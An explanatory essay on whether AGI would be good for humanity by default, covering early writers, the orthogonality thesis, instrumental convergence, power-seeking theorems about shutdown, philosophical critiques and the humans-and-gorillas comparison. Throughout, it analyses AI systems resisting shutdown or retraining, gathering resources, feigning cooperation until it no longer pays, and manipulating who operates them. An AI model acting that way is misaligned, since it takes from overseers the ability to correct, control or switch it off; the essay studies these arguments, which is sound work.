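# Would artificial general intelligence be good for humanity by default? The arguments and the comparison with humans and other animals

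## What the question asks

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as a skilled human. Superintelligence is an AI system much better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Several companies are trying to build such systems, and people who have studied the question disagree about whether they would be good for humanity if nobody took special care to make them so. Some expect that they would be, barring deliberate misuse. Others expect such machines to end up deciding what happens to people, much as people now decide what happens to gorillas. Both sides and their critics draw on biology, because humans living among other animals are the only known case of one intelligence living beside much weaker ones.

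Researchers have not agreed on what counts as AGI. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, defines it as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and tests for it with the test batteries that psychologists use on people. The AI systems of 2024 and 2025 did not meet this standard. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that they did well in subjects that reward knowledge but badly at basic functions such as storing long-term memories. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) objects to using humans as the standard, because people differ in schooling, culture and tools, and there is no agreed list of tasks on which to compare a machine with "a human". *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) goes further and denies that human thinking is general in any meaningful way. *Defining AI Agents*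 (2026) grades generality in levels instead of setting a single threshold, and places mastery of most human cognitive domains one level below mastery of all of them.

These disagreements matter more for deciding whether a particular machine counts as AGI than for deciding whether it would be good for people. A system with a poor memory and excellent computer security skills would fail the test of matching a well-educated adult, but it might still have a great deal of power over people.

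Alignment is the match between what an AI system aims at and what its makers, or people generally, want it to aim at. These two standards can conflict, since a system that does exactly what its owner wants may be very bad for everyone else. Saying that a machine has aims need not imply that it feels anything. Müller (2020), in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, counts any artificial computational system as AI if its complex behaviour helps it reach goals, and in that sense a chess program aims at checkmate.

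"Good by default" means good for humanity without special effort to make it so, beyond what developers would do anyway to make a useful product. A company that cared only about sales would still train its assistant to follow instructions and not to insult customers, so that training is part of the default. Delaying a finished, profitable product for a year to study whether it deceives its makers is not part of the default, but that study would become ordinary product work if customers refused to buy software that deceives them. Two people could therefore agree on every prediction about AGI and still disagree about whether it is good by default, because they count different work as special effort.

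### What counts as good

When people call an outcome good for humanity, they may mean that humans survive, that humans control the future, or that humans live well. An outcome can include one of these without another. Cattle are in no danger of extinction, but few people would want to live as most cattle do. A person under a kind and competent guardian may live comfortably without making any decisions. Humans could also keep full control of their future and use it to make each other miserable, as they have done before.

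Survival takes priority to some extent, because extinction would end the other two as well, but humanity could survive and still fare badly. Control matters partly for its own sake and partly because those who lack it depend on the aims of whoever has it. The computer scientist Stuart Russell is referring to this dependence when he describes the "gorilla problem", the question of whether humans can keep control of their future alongside machines more intelligent than they are.

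The answer depends heavily on the choice of measure, as a 1970 remark by the mathematician Irving John Good shows. The blogger lukeprog (2012) quotes it in a timeline of early arguments in *AI Risk & Opportunity*. Good imagined that machines had taken over, that humans had died out, and that the machines had no consciousness. He thought such a world would be pointless and have zero value, but he still ranked it above human societies in which most people lived in misery while a few lived in luxury, because he gave those societies a negative value. Someone who measures by survival will find that ranking grotesque, but it follows if one measures by total welfare and agrees with Good about how bad those societies were.

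### Three claims that people run together

Arguments about AGI tend to mix three claims: that a capable AI would have aims that are good for people, that it would have a reason or a wish to take control, and that it would succeed if it tried. Any of them can be true while the others are false.

Suppose a hospital installs a system that aims at whatever the hospital's patients would want on reflection. The staff already give the system everything it needs, so it has no reason to seek power. It runs on one locked computer, so it would not gain power if it tried. This system has good aims, but the claims that it would seek power and that it would succeed are both false.

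Suppose a trader sets up a system whose only aim is to raise the price of one company's shares. The system could pursue that aim better if no regulator could interfere, so it has a reason to take control. But the aim does the public no good, and an engineer can unplug the system.

The ability to succeed is the hardest to isolate. Suppose software clears every payment in a country, and its only aim is to clear the payment in front of it, whether the money buys medicine or pays for a murder. Extra power would be of no use to it, but if it withheld its work to extract obedience, the country would probably have to give in. Whether a very capable system could keep an aim so narrow that more power would never help is disputed.

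Ruling out a takeover does not show that the outcome would be good. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) gave the example of a bottle factory programmed for maximum output. Unsaleable bottles may bankrupt the owner before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. The harm comes from a wrong aim and a failure to intervene in time, and does not require the factory to seek power over anyone.

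Benevolent-sounding aims don't rule out a takeover either. In Jack Williamson's story *With Folded Hands* (1947), which lukeprog includes in the timeline, machines are directed to serve and obey people and guard them from harm. They end up interfering in every part of human life and lobotomising those who resist. Their aims were probably never really good, but the people who wrote such a directive would have thought they were.

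The phrase "a reason or a wish" covers two kinds of goal. We want a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it helps us reach another goal. A woman who buys a train ticket to visit her sister wants the visit for its own sake and the ticket only because it gets her there. An AI system might seek control as a final goal, as some people love power, or as an instrumental goal, because control would help it achieve whatever other goals it has. Evidence that an AI system doesn't love power is evidence only against its seeking control as a final goal.

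"Dominance" is similarly easy to confuse with control. Students of animal behaviour use "dominance" for high rank within a group, won or held by threat or force. The top hen in a flock, for example, pecks the others away from the grain. Control is the power to determine what happens to others, whether or not one wants to rule them. A beaver that dams a stream determines which trees drown and which burrows flood, but it has no rank over the animals that lived there. The Singularity Institute, a research group that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, dismissed as science fiction the idea of machines that resent their low status as a primate might. It worried instead that AI systems might compete with humans for the scarce resources humans need to survive.

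The last term from biology is natural selection, the process by which variants that leave more copies of themselves become more common. When a patient takes an antibiotic, the few bacteria that can withstand it survive and multiply until most of the bacteria in that patient can withstand it. This happens without any bacterium aiming at anything. Whether a similar process shapes AI systems, and whether it would make them inclined to dominate, are separate questions.

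### From Butler to Good

The worry predates the computer. In June 1863 Samuel Butler, later a well-known novelist, wrote a letter titled *Darwin Among the Machines* to the *Press*, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, under the name Cellarius. Charles Darwin had published *On the Origin of Species* four years earlier, and Butler applied its theory to machinery. He traced all machines back to the lever, as one might trace animals to a common ancestor, and wrote that usefulness to people had shaped machines as natural selection had shaped animals and plants. This kind of selection is domestication, in which humans decide which animals, plants or machines to copy, and for which traits.

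Butler expected humans to keep giving machines more power and more ability to regulate themselves, until the machines held supremacy over the earth. He did not think the machines would want supremacy, because they would feel no ambition, jealousy or avarice. Man would become to them what the horse and the dog are to man, and would probably be better off than in his "present wild state". The machines would treat people kindly because they needed people to feed them, repair them and, above all, reproduce them. Butler saw how much this kindness depended on machines needing people to reproduce them, since he noted that machinery already helped to make machinery and that humans had an interest in developing this capacity further.

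After describing this comfortable future, Butler called for the destruction of every machine, and added that if this was impossible, human servitude had already begun. It is hard to know how seriously to take him, because he also claims in the same letter that meat-eating has done far more to increase the happiness of the lower animals than to reduce it. Still, he describes people giving up control day by day as they tend machines they can no longer do without, a possibility that talk of machines "taking" control leaves out. His forecast is rather good for human welfare, even though humans lose control completely.

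Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, returned to the idea in a talk on *The '51 Society*, a BBC discussion programme produced in Manchester. In the talk, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, Turing (1951) expected that machines would soon surpass human powers once they could think. They would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. At some stage, he said, "we should have to expect the machines to take control", as in *Erewhon*, the 1872 novel into which Butler had worked his letter. Turing infers control directly from superior ability, without saying what the machines would aim at. Much of the later argument is about whether that inference is sound.

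Wiener, who taught at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, supplied part of what was missing. He began by arguing, against the popular view, that a machine can produce something its makers did not put into it. His example was checkers programs, which scored possible moves by giving weights to factors such as the value and mobility of the pieces. The newer programs also reviewed past games and adjusted those weights towards the ones that had gone with wins. After 10 to 20 hours of this, they could beat the people who had programmed them. That is decent evidence that a machine can surpass its maker at one task. Wiener did not claim it showed more than that, and he expected the brain to stay ahead at some level of reasoning for a long time.

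His main concern was that a fast machine might finish its task before a person understood what it was doing and could correct it. He wrote that we had therefore better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". We would now call this the alignment problem. His most serious example was a machine that learns to fight a nuclear war by playing war games. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country wants, the machine may find a policy that wins on points but destroys the country.

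Wiener also thought that intelligence and obedience conflict. A slaveholder wants a slave who is both clever enough to help and obedient, but a clever Greek slave must often have controlled a less intelligent Roman master. Such a slave has control without dominance, since his rank is the lowest in the house. The comparison is a weaker argument about machines than the bottle factory example, because a slave has wishes of his own, and whether a machine would have any is the question in dispute.

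In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) reasoned that a good enough machine could design a better one, and that an "explosion" would follow in which machines took over all the problems of science and technology. The outcome might be utopia or the extermination of the human race. He thought the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving human beings.

Good's better-known paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. Good defined this as a machine that far surpasses any person, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design better machines, which could design better ones still. He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention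 people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Later quotations often drop that condition. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build such a machine within the twentieth century, but no one did.

By 1970 Good was asking whether people could switch such a machine off. In the passage lukeprog reproduces, he suggested that the machine could recommend its own operators, see that they were well paid, and pick older men who would not worry about losing their jobs. Later it could replace them with robots. He concluded that people should watch the "motivation" of machines as they watch the motivation of politicians. He assumed that the machine already had a reason to stay on, and most of his scenario is about whether it would succeed in doing so.

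### Four positions

Present-day writers have more evidence than Good did, but they are still divided between the positions he and his predecessors set out. One position is that an intelligent system need not have good aims, because almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal (the "orthogonality thesis"), and that control would be useful for most of those goals. A second, based on a comparison between humans and gorillas, is that beings much more intelligent than people could come to decide humanity's fate.

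A third position is that being intelligent does not lead to wanting to dominate. In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and Friederich trace a version of it to Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun, who argued in 2019 that natural selection gave humans such drives and that there is no reason for machines, which did not evolve, to have them. The fourth and most hopeful position is that capable AI would be good for people unless somebody misused it.

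## The case that intelligence does not bring good aims

The position that an intelligent system need not have good aims rests on one claim about final goals and another about instrumental goals. Bostrom (2012) sets out both in *The Superintelligent Will*. He uses "intelligence" narrowly to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, so a person can be very intelligent in this sense and still want foolish or cruel things.

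### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that nearly any level of intelligence could be combined with nearly any final goal. One possible mind might care only about counting the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay, and another might calculate decimals of pi for ever. The reasoning is that a search for good plans works in the same way whatever the plans are for. Software that finds the fastest route to a hospital will also find the fastest route away from a bank robbery, and making it better at finding routes will not stop it from helping the robbers.

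Bostrom argues that a sufficiently intelligent machine would not necessarily do what is good, even if it worked out what that was. His first argument draws on David Hume, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, who thought that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without a desire. A man may sincerely believe that he ought to visit his mother and feel no inclination to go. If Hume was right, a machine could learn every truth about ethics without changing its goals.

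Many philosophers reject Hume's view that beliefs alone cannot motivate action, and some expect intelligent minds to converge on moral truths and act on them. Bostrom does not think his orthogonality thesis depends on Hume's view. Even if some beliefs can motivate by themselves, a strong enough desire for something else might override them. Very high intelligence might also fail to bring those particular beliefs, or a machine's design might be so alien that nothing in it corresponds to a belief or a desire. He admits some minor exceptions. A very simple system cannot hold a very complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wanted to become stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

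The weak reading of the thesis is that minds with great intelligence and bad or pointless goals are possible. The strong reading is that people who build intelligent machines are likely to produce such minds. The weak reading does not establish the strong one, just as we can't infer the order of a new pack of cards from the fact that cards can be in any order. Bostrom officially claims the weak one. In a footnote, he describes most combinations of intelligence and goals as "logically possible", without suggesting that any given goal would be easy to install.

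He leans towards the strong reading in his conclusion, where he writes that a superintelligence that values only the decimals of pi is "probably technically easier" to build than one that values human welfare. This was natural to think if programmers had to write the goal down, since pi has a short definition and welfare doesn't. It is less obviously true of systems that learn from enormous amounts of human writing. The weak reading seems to us hard to deny, but the strong one depends on facts about training that we can't learn from an argument about which minds are possible.

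### Means that serve almost any end

A machine built to count sand might do harm because of instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different final goals would find the same means useful, such as staying in operation and gaining resources. Stephen Omohundro, an AI researcher, argued in 2008 that advanced AI systems would have "basic drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. Bostrom credits him with the idea but dislikes the word "drive" because it suggests an urge that the machine feels. People have no drive to fill in their tax returns, for example, but they do it because failing to would interfere with nearly everything else they want.

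Self-preservation comes first on the list. If a goal lies some way in the future, an agent that is still running then can usually help bring it about. An AI system therefore has a reason to avoid being switched off, even if it places no value on its own existence. That reason is only as strong as the contribution the system expects to make, so it is weak if another machine would carry on the work equally well.

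By similar reasoning, a system has a reason to preserve its current goal. Suppose a system aims to cure malaria and its owners plan to retrain it to sell insurance. Retraining would work against its current goal, because the retrained system would do nothing about malaria. Bostrom thinks that for software, which can copy itself, preserving goals is more basic than survival. The malaria system could accept deletion if a copy with the same goal were already running. He also lists exceptions. An agent might adopt the goal of keeping its promises so that others will trade with it, and people decide to have children knowing they will come to value someone they do not yet care about.

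The case for self-improvement is that better reasoning leads to better decisions on any subject. Exceptions are more common here, because intelligence takes time and energy, and an agent with good advisers may not need much of its own. The sea squirt larva, for example, swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself for life, and digests part of its brain. Bostrom expects the reason to self-improve to be strongest for an agent with open-ended goals and a chance of becoming the first superintelligence, since that agent might shape the whole future.

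The last items on the list are resources and the technology for using them. Matter, energy and computing power can serve almost any goal, and a system with advanced technology could use more of them than people can. Even a modest goal could lead a system to seek many resources. Bostrom's example is a machine whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could keep checking the count and building better instruments for checking, since each test makes success slightly more certain. It would do this only if it had nothing better to do and could use the extra resources without giving up anything it values, and it would stop if it were designed to stop at 99% confidence. Bostrom also allows that agents may not find expansion worthwhile if they lack technology that makes it easy or have rivals of similar strength.

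Humans can affect how many digits of pi a system computes because they might interfere with it, and because they occupy land and use energy. The argument is also a reason for caution about good behaviour, since a system that cooperates with people to get more digits will stop cooperating once it expects to get more without them. Until then, it may behave just like a system with good aims.

### A theorem about shutdown

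The informal argument may merely attribute human ambition to machines. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) replaced it with a mathematical argument. They used Markov decision processes, which are simplified worlds with states, actions, and the probability that each action leads from one state to another. A reward function represents the goal by giving every state a number. An optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that collects as much reward as possible. Turner and colleagues held the world fixed, varied the goal, and asked which actions were optimal for most goals.

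There are infinitely many reward functions, so "Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" has to define "most". It takes a reward function and shuffles which states get which rewards. All the reward functions that can be made this way form a family. An action tends to be optimal if, in every family, at least as many reward functions favour it as favour the alternative.

Suppose a robot can either let its staff switch it off permanently or stay on and settle in any one of three rooms. There are 24 ways to assign the values 10, 6, 3 and 0 to these four outcomes. The robot should accept shutdown in the 6 cases where shutdown gets the 10, and stay on in the 18 where one of the rooms does. If each outcome is equally likely to be the most valued, three goals in four favour staying on. With 99 rooms, the proportion would rise to 99 in 100.

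The proof swaps the values that a goal assigns to different outcomes. If a goal favours shutdown, exchanging the value of shutdown with the value of the first room produces a goal that favours the first room. Doing the same with the second and third rooms produces two more goals, so each goal that favours shutdown corresponds to three that favour staying on. Turner and colleagues proved that at least half of each family of goals favours the larger set of outcomes. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) proved the version that counts multiples, which gives the three-to-one ratio in the example.

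The result about shutdown applies to agents that care about where they end up in the long run. An agent that cared only about the next moment would be as likely to prefer being off as being on. The result applies to a patient agent playing Pac-Man, the video game in which ghosts chase the player through a maze. If a ghost catches the player, the game ends in one final state, whereas dodging the ghost keeps thousands of other outcomes possible. Most reward functions therefore favour dodging the ghost, even though the great majority have nothing to do with the usual score.

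Turner and colleagues also gave "power" an exact meaning, as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. For a state s they define it as

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here R(s) is the reward in s, V(s, γ) is the most reward the agent can collect starting from s, E is the average over a range of reward functions, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that is higher for more patient agents. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the state the agent is already in, and the fraction in front keeps the total from growing without limit as patience increases. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, a state of permanent shutdown has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. A state where the agent can either stay or move permanently to one other state has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two draws.

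More power is not always the better choice. In one small world that Turner and colleagues built, one action leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and another to a state with a power of 2/3, yet the first action is best for only a third of randomly drawn goals and is a detour for the rest.

The first paper had a serious gap, because it assumed optimal behaviour and real AI systems rarely behave optimally. Turner and Tadepalli showed that a system need not be optimal if it is retargetable, meaning that changing its settings can redirect it from one outcome to others. The theorem does not apply to a program that always walks into the ghost, whatever its settings. They also discuss *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which a player explores a temple full of traps. An older learning method called DQN never gets out of the first room under any of the reward settings they consider, so choosing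 among those settings cannot make it leave. A method that explores better can learn to leave, and then more of the possible rewards favour leaving. They speculate that more capable training methods will generally be more retargetable, and that machines have not resisted shutdown in earnest because they lacked the competence.

### From possible goals to likely ones

Three quarters is the share of possible goals that favour staying on. It is the chance that a particular machine would favour staying on only if the machine is equally likely to value each of the four outcomes most, and developers do not choose goals at random. Suppose that training makes 90% of the likely goals favour shutdown when the staff ask for it, and spreads the remaining 10% evenly over the four outcomes. The chance that the machine favours staying on is then 10% of three quarters, or 7.5%. The theorem still holds, because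 18 of the 24 shuffles still favour staying on, but the shuffles are no longer equally likely.

Training could also make goals that favour staying on more likely, because developers reward systems for finishing tasks and a system cannot finish a task while it is switched off. If half of the likely goals always favoured staying on and the rest were random, the share of goals favouring it would rise from 75% to 87.5%. So the theorem does not settle how often real systems would resist being switched off. Estimating that probability requires studying how likely training is to produce different goals.

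Even a 7.5% chance that a system favours staying on may be far too high. It would hardly matter in a machine that sorts parcels, but few people would accept it in one that runs the electricity grid. If a country deployed 20 powerful systems with independent goals, the chance that at least one favoured staying on would be about 79%. Independence is a doubtful assumption, since developers often train systems by similar methods, but if the systems' goals were correlated, they could all resist shutdown together.

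Turner and colleagues acknowledge this limit, noting that some shuffles are more likely than others in practice and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, though they suspect that good ones may be hard to specify. They say they have not proved that superintelligent machines would seek power. Turner and Tadepalli add that their results are no cause for concern when an AI's aims match human interests, and that a robot mapmaker that avoids being switched off might be just what its owners want. They also distinguish the reward developers use in training from the goals a system ends up with, which may differ.

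### What philosophers make of the convergence claim

Philosophers have since asked whether the claim about power holds even if goals are random. J. Dmitri Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), accepted that some means are useful for most ends but denied that gaining power is one of them. He also warned that if "power" means the ability to pursue one's ends effectively and without giving anything up, then power is useful by definition, and we learn nothing about how a machine would behave. David Thorstad examined the theorems about power and concluded that they do not strongly support fears of catastrophe. Both philosophers mainly argued that the case was incomplete, and neither claimed to have shown that machines would not seek power.

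Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, tries to defend the part of the claim that is right. He defines an agent's power by the set of lotteries it can bring about, where a lottery is a list of outcomes with a probability for each. He then considers an agent whose goals are random, meaning that every shuffle of its values over the outcomes is equally likely, no pattern of values is ruled out, and the agent is not indifferent to everything. The agent always chooses the option with the highest probability-weighted value according to its own goals.

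If one option gives access to every lottery that another does, plus others, such an agent is more likely to choose it. If the option widens the range in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it and would accept at least a small risk to get it. Survival roughly fits this pattern, because a running machine can do nothing and get whatever would have happened without it. Free information also fits, because an agent that has learnt something can still act as though it had not. Good, who had imagined the ultraintelligent machine, published a theorem close to this last point in 1966.

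These results partly answer Gallow. Tarsney defines power without reference to the agent's own ends, so power is not useful by definition, and the definition yields predictions about what an agent would give up or risk for power. Tarsney concedes that the mathematics is elementary. The conditions are also demanding, because real choices nearly always remove some options while adding others. A civil servant who enters politics gains influence but gives up a quiet life, so neither position offers everything the other does.

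Tarsney proves that no definition of power can rank every pair of options and still predict which one a random agent is more likely to choose. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. One option lets the agent rule out any one of them, leaving the other three with a 1/3 chance each. Another lets it raise any one of them to a 1/2 chance, leaving the other three with 1/6 each. An agent that finds three outcomes perfect and one worthless should rule out the worthless one, because that guarantees a perfect result, while the other option gives at most a 5/6 chance of one. An agent that finds one outcome perfect and three worthless should boost the perfect one, because that gives it a 1/2 chance of a perfect result instead of 1/3. So most agents will rule an outcome out if most are easy to please, and will choose the boost if most are hard to please. Both cases are compatible with complete impartiality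 about which outcomes are good, so we cannot tell which option counts as more powerful just from knowing that the goals are random.

This limits the claim's use for prediction, but Tarsney makes an exception that matters a great deal for superintelligence. An agent that could bring about any outcome with certainty would have every lottery available, so no expected-value maximiser would prefer any other situation. Near-absolute power would be nearly as attractive. The difficulty of comparing smaller amounts of power therefore hardly matters for a machine with a good chance of such power. But convergence may be little help in predicting what a machine would do in a world of many strong rivals, where seeking power is risky and absolute power is out of reach.

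Power in Tarsney's sense also need not come at anyone's expense. If several friends order a pizza and each would gladly accept any topping another proposed, each has absolute power over the pizza. Conflict arises when agents want different things and will not defer to each other, so an argument about human disempowerment also needs the premise that humans and AI will be in that position.

The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne accept that some traditional arguments for convergence may fail under total ignorance of a machine's goals. They reply that people will know something about its circumstances. If companies constantly delete AI systems, replace them with newer ones and frustrate most of their goals, a desire for survival or power is more likely to lead to disaster. They would estimate the danger from the probability that AI systems seek power, the probability that humans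 treat them badly, and the probability of a catastrophe if both happen. Convergence is one of several considerations for them, and it only needs to lower the chance that alignment succeeds by a few percentage points. This is a reasonable defence, but it is a much weaker claim than that machines would seek power by default.

### One notion of intelligence or two

Vincent Müller and the philosopher Michael Cannon raise another objection to the orthogonality thesis, arguing that the case for existential risk uses "intelligence" in two senses. The claim that machines will surpass people and escape their control refers to general intelligence, which includes whatever people do when they think. The orthogonality thesis refers only to skill at finding means to a given end. But people also reflect on their ends and sometimes give them up. If a superintelligent machine can do everything people can,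 it can do this too, so we can't assume it will keep pursuing a goal such as counting sand. If it can't, it lacks an ability that people have, and the claim that it would escape human control needs a separate defence.

Bostrom anticipated part of this by separating intelligence from rationality in a fuller sense. He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pains except those that will fall on a Tuesday. When planning his week, the man would choose agony on Tuesday over a slight ache on Wednesday. Parfit thought this irrational. Bostrom does not dispute that, but points out that the man could still be superb at planning. A machine might likewise fall short of full rationality and still have great influence on the world.

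On this reply, "intelligence" can mean skill at finding means to an end both in the claim that a machine could escape control and in the claim that intelligence does not bring good aims. To escape control, a machine would need to use that skill to predict its operators, persuade people, write software and acquire money. It might also need to understand ethics to predict what people will object to, but it could do that without being ethical, just as a con man can understand honesty without being honest.

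The reply is strong against the charge that the argument is invalid, but weaker as an account of what real machines would be like. In practice, the ability to question one's aims might be hard to separate from general reasoning, so training that produced one might tend to produce the other. A machine that reflected on its aims would still have to judge them by some standard, and if it used the aims it already had, it might keep its goal of counting sand. Müller and Cannon's objection makes it less safe to assume that a very capable machine would keep a silly goal, but it gives no reason to think the new goal would be good for people.

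### From "not guaranteed" to "likely"

The orthogonality thesis and instrumental convergence together establish that a machine's intelligence does not guarantee that its aims are good or that it would leave people alone, but they do not show that bad aims are likely. *Counterarguments to the basic AI risk case*, an essay from AI Impacts, a project that studies the future of AI, lists several gaps in the reasoning from the first claim to the second.

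One gap in the argument about resources is that it applies to a machine that always takes whatever action best serves its goal. No physical machine can always compute that action, and some may not come close. A household robot built from a huge number of reflexes, such as moving north when in the hallway, might tidy the house reliably without ever looking for new ways to keep it tidy, such as locking the family out. Customers may well prefer such systems because they are predictable. But Tarsney expects economic pressure to lead developers to build systems that act more and more on their own, because a machine that can carry out a complex plan unaided can replace a worker.

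Nearly good aims might also be good enough. Humans differ in their values, and most people do not regard a future shaped by someone else's values as a catastrophe. AI Impacts attributes the opposing view, that human values are fragile, to the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. If the dislike of boredom were left out, for instance, the best possible future might be one perfect moment repeated for ever. AI Impacts replies that a face without a nose looks terrible too, but software that learns from photographs hardly ever leaves out the nose. People tend to omit whole components when they write a list from memory. This is a good reply for systems that have really learnt the values in their training examples. It does not address a system that has learnt to imitate those values while aiming at something else, and AI Impacts grants that such a system's goals could be almost anything.

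How far ahead a system's goals extend also matters. Someone who cares only about winning the timed chess game in front of her has no reason to leave and earn money for a better coach. A system whose goals end with the present task would have just as little reason to gather resources or to prevent its own shutdown next week. Bostrom's argument for self-preservation depends on the system having a goal about the future. Developers could avoid giving systems such goals, but many of the most valuable jobs take years, and a company that asks an AI system to make it profitable over the next decade has given the system a long-term goal.

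## The case from humans and gorillas

Gorillas are far stronger than people, but whether any gorillas will be alive in a century depends mainly on what people do. Stuart Russell named the gorilla problem after this fact in *Human Compatible* (2019), his book on keeping control of AI. The argument behind it has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Humans settle the fate of the other great apes.
2. They can do so because they are more intelligent.
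3. AI systems could become more intelligent than humans.
4. So AI systems could come to settle the fate of humans.

In *AGI safety from first principles* (2020), the AI researcher Richard Ngo calls his version the "second species" argument, because humanity might become only the second most powerful "species" on Earth. He sees a significant chance that, without a concerted effort to prevent it, people will build superintelligent machines, these will be autonomous agents with large-scale goals, their goals will conflict with ours, and they will gain control of humanity's future. Ngo is most confident that people will build superintelligence and least confident that the machines would be autonomous agents with large-scale goals, a claim missing from the numbered argument.

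The third premise has support from outside biology. Joseph Carlsmith, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, compares brains with computers in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). Neurons fire at most hundreds of times a second, while a computer's clock can tick two billion times. Signals in the brain travel at most hundreds of metres a second, about a million times slower than light in a cable. The brain must also run on about 20 watts and fit inside a skull. These figures make it hard to believe that the human brain is the best reasoner physics allows, though they don't show how much better a machine could reason, because clock speed is not speed of thought.

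### Wanting to rule and being able to decide

Some people conclude from the comparison with gorillas that AI will want to rule us (the ambition reading). Others conclude only that our fate would depend on the AI's aims, whatever they turned out to be, as the gorillas' fate depends on our aims (the dependence reading).

The way humans affect gorillas is poor evidence of an ambition to rule them. A company that clears a forest for timber has no wish to rule the gorillas in it and may not know they are there. A ranger who arrests poachers has no wish to rule them either. Both help determine what happens to the gorillas without dominating them.

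The psychologist Steven Pinker objects that stories of machine takeover project an "alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence, and Yann LeCun says that AI will have no instinct for self-preservation unless people build one in. Russell answers both by appealing to instrumental convergence in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (*IEEE Spectrum*, 2019). If he is right, a form of the ambition reading still holds, because the machine would seek control as a means to its goals, not for its own sake. If Pinker and LeCun are right, the ambition reading fails but the dependence reading still holds, since the timber company did not need a love of power either. The exception to the dependence reading would be a machine that had no aims of its own and only carried out orders, in which case our fate would depend on whoever gave them.

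*Keep The Future Human*, an essay against building AGI, gives an extreme version of the dependence reading. Its chapter *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?* compares a person commanding a superintelligence to a fern controlling General Motors. It argues that even if the company's bylaws required it to do what the fern wanted, the two differ too much in speed and range of action for the fern to control anything. In the chapter's example, the fern charms a first-grader, who writes instructions for a second-grader, and so on up to the chief executive. The company then serves the fern roughly to the extent that its executives and shareholders happen to care about children and ferns.

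The essay supports this with Ashby's law of requisite variety, a principle from cybernetics which says, roughly, that a controller needs as many possible responses as the controlled system has ways to vary. But a controller who cares about only a few outcomes needs far fewer. Shareholders can dismiss a chief executive without following most of her decisions, if they can tell when something they care about is going wrong and she can't stop the vote. Ashby's law does not establish whether people could meet those two conditions with a superintelligence.

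Dependence need not be bad for the weaker side. The same essay says that a world of powerful, uncontrolled AI might be good for humans. It notes that people have developed ethical systems under which they treat some other species well, except in factory farms. So someone who accepts the dependence reading still needs a view about what the machines would aim for. Ngo's premise is that their goals would conflict with ours, but he bases it on arguments about training, not on the comparison with apes.

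### Carlsmith's version and its limits

Carlsmith's version of the argument uses chimpanzees. Humans control what happens to chimpanzees, and the reason seems to be intelligence rather than physical strength. If chimpanzees could have chosen whether to build humans, they should have been careful, and by the same reasoning people should be careful about building agents more intelligent than themselves. Carlsmith calls this argument "suggestive, but far from airtight".

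He points out that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled the fate of mice. So greater intelligence does not always bring control. People's control over other species also has limits. Rats, for example, are hard to get rid of.

A single human without help or education would plausibly do worse than a chimpanzee in many environments. This counts against the second premise as people usually imagine it, with one clever brain facing a less clever one. The humans who decide what happens to gorillas have tools, institutions and knowledge that other people taught them. Carlsmith replies that AI systems could form groups and use technology too. Unlike the untaught human, they would also start with much of what humans have written down. But people have that knowledge as well, so sharing it would not by itself give a machine the advantage over people that people have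 over chimpanzees.

Carlsmith considers another limit of the comparison more important: chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution, while people can control many aspects of how they build AI and how much power they give it. Russell concedes the general point in *Human Compatible*, writing that AI, "unlike aliens, is something over which we have some say".

If developers can choose a machine's aims, they can leave out a wish to rule, which answers the ambition reading as far as final goals go. It does not answer the dependence reading if people then build a very powerful machine and put it in charge of everything, because they would still depend on it even if they chose its aims well. To avoid dependence, they would have to withhold power from the machine or keep a reliable way of taking it back.

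Having a say in the process also doesn't guarantee the result one wants. The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer has imagined a world in which humans are aligned with ants. In the first of several fictional memoirs, a man building a bridge for his colony hears a cry and hurls his spear at an anteater, with little regard for his own safety. Conitzer argues that no version of such humans seems completely satisfactory from the ants' point of view. The example illustrates how hard it is to specify good aims for a much more capable being. It may exaggerate the difficulty for humans, because ants cannot explain what they want or object to proposed aims.

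The writer Magnus Vinding expands on this difference in *Chimps, Humans, and AI* (2020). He argues that chimpanzees can hardly understand human politics or science, whereas people can already say a good deal about any future machine, since it would have to obey physics and would face competition that economics and game theory describe. He quotes the economist Robin Hanson, who thinks goldfish fail to understand us mainly because, unlike humans, they seem incapable of abstract thought.

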